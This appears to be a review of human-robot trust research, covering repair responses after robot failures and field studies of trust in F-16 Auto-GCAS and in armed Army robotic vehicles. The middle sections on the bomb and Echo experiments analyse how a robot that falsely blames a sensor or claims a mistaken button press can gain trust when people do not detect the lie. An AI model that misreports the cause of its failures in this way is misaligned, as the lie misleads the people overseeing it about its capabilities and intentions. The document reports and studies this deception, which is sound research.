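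In *A Robot Should Compensate for Its Mistakes*, Nagy, Khavas and colleagues (2025) tested apology, denial, explanation, compensation and silence in an online game with a robot that repeatedly let its partner down. Moral violations damaged moral trust and people's willingness to work with the robot again more than performance violations did. Compensation was the most effective response, increasing trust and willingness to collaborate and reducing discomfort. Nagy's thesis, which tested the same five responses, found that the two kinds of violation didn't differ in their effect on performance trust. Cheating can evidently lower people's opinion of a robot's skill too, though in the laboratory study it did so less than bad play.

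Compensation may work well for either of two reasons. It requires the robot's maker to give something up, at least if the robot keeps its word, whereas a careless maker can programme an apology as easily as a careful one can. It also reduces the person's loss. Moral trust covers more than goodwill, so gains in moral trust don't show that compensation makes a robot seem to care about its partner.

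### The advantage of calling a choice an error

The bomb experiment suggests that a robot can benefit from lying about why it failed. A robot that chose the faster route and admits it can expect ratings of about 2.8 for ability, 2.7 for benevolence and 3.2 for integrity. If it falsely blames its sensor, it can expect about 3.0, 3.8 and 3.8. Kox and colleagues had predicted that admitting a failure would lower a partner's ability rating, which would have made this lie less attractive. In their results, the lie is rated no worse than the truth on any of the three scales, as long as nobody finds out.

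The false account would also lead people to fix the wrong thing. A scout who believes it might ask for a better sensor, or keep the robot away from places where bombs are hard to detect. The robot would still take the dangerous route the next time it was late, even with a new sensor.

*I Don't Believe You* (Sebo, Krishnamurthi and Scassellati, 2019) reports an experiment that comes close to testing such a lie. Each of 82 people played ten rounds of a space-shooting game against a small humanoid robot called Echo. A player could sometimes freeze the opponent's spaceship for 15 seconds. Before the third round, Echo promised not to do this, and then it did. It immediately said either that it had hit the wrong button or "Yes! You're immobilized!" After the round, it either apologised or denied pressing the button.

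| Echo's first reaction | Echo's later message | Froze Echo at the first chance | Trust in Echo (1 to 7) | Agreed that Echo lied (1 to 7) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| "Wrong button" | Apology | 14% | 3.54 | 5.05 |
| "Wrong button" | Denial | 29% | 2.73 | About 5.7 |
| Delight | Apology | 30% | 2.88 | 6.50 |
| Delight | Denial | 60% | About 3.2 | 5.05 |

(The two approximate figures are calculations from the other published results.)

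Trust was highest when Echo said it had hit the wrong button and apologised. It was significantly lower when Echo showed delight and then apologised for breaking its promise (p = .042), although this account was more accurate. The researchers had programmed Echo to freeze every participant in the third round, so the wrong-button explanation was false. Some of the difference in trust probably comes from Echo's delight, which would annoy people whatever it said later. The trust score covered the robot's trustworthiness in general and can't be divided into competence and benevolence.

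Denial seemed to help a little when Echo had acted with obvious delight, but the difference between 2.9 and 3.2 wasn't statistically significant. Sebo and colleagues compare their results with a 2004 study by Kim and colleagues, in which people watched job interviews with accountants accused of filing a client's taxes wrongly. Apologising worked better for an accountant accused of not knowing the rules, and denial worked better for one accused of misfiling on purpose. Sebo and colleagues warn against choosing a robot's response this way. A robot that presents a broken promise as a mistake may mislead people about its capabilities and intentions.

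### Whether people notice

None of these experiments gave people a record of what the robot had done and asked whether its account was true. The closest evidence is the question about whether Echo had lied, and the answers aren't encouraging. On that question, people gave the highest rating to the robot that admitted breaking its promise. They rated the robot that celebrated freezing them and then denied pressing the button 1.5 points lower, although it had plainly contradicted itself.

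People may have taken the question to be about the promise rather than the excuse. Echo's confession confirmed that it had broken the promise on purpose, whereas its denial left some room for doubt. Many people do seem to have noticed the contradiction, since 60% of those who heard the denial froze the robot as soon as they could. Sebo and colleagues think these people acted out of immediate anger, then judged the robot more calmly in the questionnaire at the end.

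A false account is most dangerous when it sounds ordinary. Suppose the scout initially thinks there is a 70% chance that the robot missed the bomb and a 30% chance that it chose the risk. If robots that choose the risk always blame their sensors, hearing about a weak sensor should leave the second probability at 30%. If they do so half the time, it should fall to:

(0.3 × 0.5) / (0.3 × 0.5 + 0.7) = 0.18

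People should completely rule out that a robot took a deliberate risk only if robots never lie about this. In the bomb experiment, students seemed to do so, because their belief in the robot's benevolence returned to its original level after the robot blamed its sensors. The students had been given no reason to be suspicious, so their reaction may be a poor guide to how an experienced soldier would react.

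When evidence later proved a denial of deliberate wrongdoing false, however, people in Kim and colleagues' study trusted the accountant less than if the accountant had apologised. This gives a maker a reason to have its robots tell the truth only if it expects an investigation to uncover the evidence.

The pattern of failures could help show the cause. If a weak sensor is to blame, the robot should miss bombs about as often when it has plenty of time as when it is late. If it is choosing risky routes to save time, the failures should cluster on late missions. Suppose half of all missions run late. A scout who has seen four failures, all on late missions, can't conclude much, because a faulty sensor would produce that pattern by chance one time in 16. An organisation with records of 30 failures, 24 of them on late missions, would have a much stronger case, because a faulty sensor would produce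 at least that many late failures less than one time in 1,000. Even then, the organisation would have to check whether the sensor works worse when the robot is moving fast.

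## Studies of people who work with deployed systems

US Air Force F-16s carry the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System, or Auto-GCAS, which takes control when the aircraft is about to hit the ground, pulls up, and returns control to the pilot. It is meant for pilots who are disoriented or have blacked out under high acceleration. It has one manoeuvre and a fixed rule for using it, so it counts as automation rather than autonomy. But the pilots' lives depend on it, and they can switch it off. Researchers began asking test pilots about the system before it entered service, and later surveyed operational pilots over three years.

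### Staying out of the pilot's way

The system compares the aircraft's predicted path with a stored map of the terrain. If the path runs into the ground, the system waits until the last moment, then rolls the wings level and pulls up at five times the force of gravity. Niedober, Ho and colleagues (2014), in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational and Automation Factors on Human-Automation Trust*, list the designers' rules in order of priority: do no harm to the pilot or aircraft, do not interfere with the mission, and, last, avoid hitting the ground, which is the system's whole purpose.

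This order makes sense because emergencies are rare. Suppose a pilot needs rescuing once in 5,000 flights, and an overcautious system intervenes needlessly once in 100. It will interrupt the pilot 50 times for every rescue, and the pilot will probably switch it off long before a rescue is needed. Pilots had already switched off earlier systems that gave too many needless warnings. To set the timing, the designers had pilots fly towards terrain, pull up when they reached their own limit, and rate their anxiety. Pilots accepted an automatic recovery if it began no more than 1.5 seconds before the last moment when it could still clear the ground.

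Lyons, Ho and colleagues (2015), in *Trust-Based Analysis of an Air Force Collision Avoidance System*, interviewed 15 test pilots and found that they trusted the system mainly because it avoided false alarms. Its reliability and a display that showed when it was about to act also contributed to their trust. The pilots also liked that they knew the manoeuvre from training.

A needless pull-up could damage either belief. The pilot might conclude that the system had misjudged the ground, a failure of competence, or that it had judged the ground correctly but gave too little weight to the mission, a failure of shared intent. The Wright-Patterson AFB article *711 HPW researches Human-Machine Trust* contrasts Auto-GCAS with another design that annoyed people because it had "zero shared intent with its users and got in their way".

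Koltai, Ho and colleagues, in *Influence of Cultural, Organizational, and Automation Capability on Human Automation Trust*, also studied 15 test pilots and interpreted the result in terms of goodwill. They suggest that systems should show "benevolent intentions", for example by avoiding false alarms. The pilots themselves said that the system didn't act sooner than they would have, so they trusted it not to interfere. That is a belief about shared priorities, and a pilot could hold it without thinking that the system or anyone behind it was kind.

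### Trust in the people behind the system

Most of the test pilots strongly agreed that they trusted the engineers and managers who developed Auto-GCAS, that these people were competent, and that they could have honest conversations with them. Pilots told Koltai and colleagues that they had trusted the system more, even before flying with it, because they thought the teams were competent. Their belief about the makers had evidently carried over to the machine, as Lee and See would expect, but the pilots were talking about the makers' skill rather than their motives.

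Motives may have mattered too. Lyons (2015) includes "emotional ties to fallen Airmen" in a list of what built trust among the test pilots, managers and engineers. Engineers told Niedober and colleagues that they felt responsible for the lives of the pilots testing the system. The engineers also seem to have known what pilots wanted. On a ten-level scale of automation, 80% of the engineers and 65% of the test pilots said the highest level they would accept was one where the computer does the whole job and must then tell the human what it did. At the top of the scale, the computer decides whether to tell anyone. So most of these pilots would give up control of the aircraft but wanted a report afterwards.

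Test pilots also said they were more likely to trust a new technology if a fellow pilot presented it rather than a manager or an engineer. Koltai and colleagues found that some decision makers believed good pilots don't crash and so wouldn't need such a system. The system's supporters therefore presented it as an improvement for combat as well as safety. A pilot who heard only about safety might have wondered whether the Air Force thought pilots were careless.

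These findings suggest people's view of an organisation affects their trust in its machines, but they come from an unusually favourable case. The Air Force loses an aircraft and perhaps a pilot in every crash, so its interests and the pilot's are nearly the same. A shopper who meets a security robot has much less reason to assume its owner shares their interests. Koltai and colleagues also warn that test pilots who helped develop the system may have been biased in its favour, and that interviews can't establish what caused their trust.

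### Three years with operational pilots

Operational pilots had no part in building Auto-GCAS. *A Longitudinal Field Study of Auto-GCAS Acceptance and Trust* (Ho, Sadler and colleagues, 2017) describes interviews with F-16 pilots during the first year of the study. Lyons summarises all three years of surveys and interviews.

| Year | Pilots surveyed | Pilots interviewed | Activation rate | Trust |
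| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| First | 142 | 168 | About 10% | Moderate at best, and highly variable |
| Second | 100 | 131 | About 20% | Moderate to high |
| Third | 77 | 103 | About 34% | Very high, and universal |

The activation rate appears to be the share of pilots who had experienced the system taking over. If so, about two thirds of the pilots in the third year had never experienced it, yet trust was very high across the group. Most of them must have based their trust on other evidence, such as training and what colleagues had told them.

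In the first year, pilots knew little about the system and were often confused about it. Early errors had made them uncertain, and some units flew with it switched off. Both good and bad stories about it circulated, and some of the bad ones were false. During the earlier study of test pilots, Koltai and colleagues heard gossip that the system didn't work, based on the crash of an aircraft that didn't have it.

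Proven saves did much to raise pilots' trust in the system. Wright-Patterson AFB's *AFOSR study evaluates trust in autonomous systems* mentions the first F-16 that the system was credited with saving, in Syria. Lyons calls an early save a strong boost to trust, but the tipping point came in the second year, with a video of the system saving a student pilot. By the third year the video had become "kind of legendary". Pilots also learned about the system in training and practised the recovery by triggering it themselves.

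A save is excellent evidence of competence but weaker evidence of whose interests the system serves, because an Air Force that cared only about its aircraft would have wanted the same pull-up. The video couldn't show what a system would do if it had to choose between a pilot and the mission, which is what worries the pilot with the drone wingman.

The first-year survey comes closest to separating beliefs about competence from beliefs about benevolence. Pilots' trust was independently related to the system's performance, its perceived benefits, and how far they expected automation to be perfect. But people can see a system's benefits without believing in anyone's goodwill, just as a driver can value a seat belt without thinking about the manufacturer's motives.

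Unwanted activations damaged trust less than the test-pilot interviews would suggest. A new kind of nuisance activation caused growing concern in the second year, but trust kept rising. By the third year a fix was on its way, and Lyons notes that pilots understood the problem, could predict it, and could do something about it. Lyons also thinks that the most important factors after the early errors were what pilots blamed for them and whether they had technical information. This fits the bomb experiment, in which the explanation for a failure changed what people concluded from it, although there the explanation came from the machine itself.

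The rise in trust may partly reflect who took part. The number of pilots surveyed fell by nearly half over the three years, and pilots who disliked the system may have been less willing to answer questions about it again. But the researchers also used the results to help engineers improve the system, so pilots in the third year may have been right to trust it more.

Koltai and colleagues studied calibration more directly by asking test pilots to graph their trust against the system's capability. The 11 who did so tended to start with too little trust and end just below the line where trust matches capability. The pilots judged the capability themselves, so the graphs show only how well their trust matched their own opinion of the system.

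There were also signs of possible misuse and disuse. Three of the 15 test pilots said Auto-GCAS would change how they flew, and one reported being more comfortable flying lower with it. Others thought it would be good for their colleagues but unnecessary for themselves. Those pilots might leave the system switched off even if they believe that it works and that the Air Force wants to protect them.

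### Crews who preferred to do the work themselves

Trust was lower in an Army exercise with much newer machines. Brewer, Baker and colleagues, in *Evaluation of Human-Autonomy Team Trust for Weaponized Robotic Combat Vehicles*, studied soldiers at Fort Carson, Colorado, in 2020. Crews in manned vehicles worked with unmanned, armed ones in live-fire gunnery and other training exercises. The crews often achieved qualifying gunnery scores but rated their trust as low to moderate. They chose to do many tasks by hand and were slow to adopt the technology, even after substantial training.

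Brewer and colleagues suggest that the crews may have held back from using the automation because it was new to them and still at an early stage of development. Their reluctance would then mainly reflect doubts about competence, which would be reasonable with an unfinished machine. But a soldier may also work by hand out of habit, or because it is quicker than finding the right menu. The reported trust levels don't distinguish beliefs about the vehicles' competence from beliefs about their priorities. The gunnery scores don't show how competent the machines were either, because a crew that does the work itself can score well with a poor machine.

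In *Improving the State of the Art for Training Human-AI Teams* (2023), McCarthy, Asiala and colleagues asked 12 employees of the US company Sonalysts with military backgrounds what would make them trust an autonomous teammate. The most common answer, from three people, was that they would need to understand how the machine makes decisions. Two wanted it to signal when a problem was beyond its limits. One of these two wanted "a confidence level on any particular data point" and enough training to become familiar with the machine. Respondents said that surprising or erratic behaviour would reduce their trust.

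Almost all these answers concern competence or understanding. One person mentioned "alignment with mission", which was the closest any answer came to shared intent, and nobody asked for a machine that cared about its teammates. Goodwill could still matter to them in practice. They had little or no experience of such machines, and may not have imagined a situation in which a machine's priorities differed from theirs.

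People may also be poor judges of what affects their trust. For an Air Force project, *The role of benevolence in trust of autonomous systems*, Atkinson (2015) asked people which qualities of an autonomous system mattered to them. When the question gave no specific context, the answers poorly predicted what people decided to delegate. Atkinson also designed a simulated urban rescue to study when people see a robot as benevolent, but the project ended before the trials were complete.

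Pilots raise questions about a machine's character when they imagine a more advanced one. Lyons and colleagues mention pilots' concern that an autonomous wingman would have no "human thinker" in the cockpit, which might be a worry about its judgement or its loyalty. In *The complex relationship of AI ethics and trust in human-AI teaming*, pilots considered how they would react if an AI teammate behaved unethically. They tended to see an immature machine as something like a child, unable to bear moral responsibility. Once they felt it had matured, unethical actions would probably lower their trust. They would then want to understand its reasoning, though they doubted they could, and would expect it to indicate that it was improving. These reactions are hypothetical and concern integrity more than benevolence, but they suggest that pilots might judge the same act differently as a machine becomes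 more capable.

### Workers who call a machine a teammate

Some people bring up goodwill when they talk about the machines they work with. In one survey, about a third of workers called their intelligent technology a teammate, and benevolence was among the reasons they gave.

It is less clear that goodwill made them see the machine as a teammate. Lyons and colleagues argue that people can come to see a machine as a teammate when they and the machine depend closely on each other. A worker who relies on a scheduling program all day might start calling it a teammate because of that reliance, and mention its helpfulness only when a researcher asks why. "It helps me" could also describe a very competent tool. To separate these possibilities, researchers could ask the same workers whether the program would still help them if doing so cost their employer money, since a worker could be certain of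 the program's skill and still say no.

### Why field studies can't isolate a self-report

When Auto-GCAS detects a possible collision, two arrowheads called chevrons appear on the pilot's display. They move towards each other and meet when the pull-up begins. This simple self-report shows the pilot what the system is about to do, but not how confident it is or what its priorities are.

Test pilots said the chevrons helped them anticipate the system, but disagreed about whether they should be on by default. Some feared that pilots would use them as a gauge for flying closer to the ground. By the third year of the field study, the Air Force had made the chevrons part of training and operations for strafing, in which pilots fire at ground targets. An hour-long laboratory session could hardly have shown how pilots would find a second use for a safety display, or how a single video could change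 a whole community's opinion.

But the field study can't show how much the chevrons contributed to trust, because over the same three years pilots also saw the video, practised the recovery, and heard about more saves. If pilots chose whether to use the chevrons, comparing those who did with those who didn't wouldn't solve the problem. Suppose half of all pilots trust the system, and 80% of those who do switch the chevrons on, compared with 40% of the others. Then 67% of the pilots with chevrons would trust the system, against 25% of those without, even if the chevrons had no effect on trust.

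*Flight Testing an Optionally Piloted Aircraft* (Wang, Hou and colleagues, 2025) reviews over 200 hours of test flights from 2021 to 2023 to examine how trust changes over time. It draws on Lee and See's distinction between process, performance and purpose, so it can treat a pilot's doubts about how well an aircraft flies separately from doubts about what it is for. But if an aircraft announces that it is unsure just before it makes a poor landing, even a detailed record of the flight can't show how the pilot would have reacted to the same landing without the announcement.

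Koltai and colleagues propose a simulator experiment in which only some pilots have the chevrons, and researchers measure how low the pilots fly and how much they trust the system. A similar test might be possible in service. An air force adding a confidence display to its aircraft could choose at random which squadrons got it first, and ask all the pilots separate questions about the system's skill and its priorities. The main difficulty would be that pilots talk to each other, so stories about the new display would soon reach those who didn't have it.
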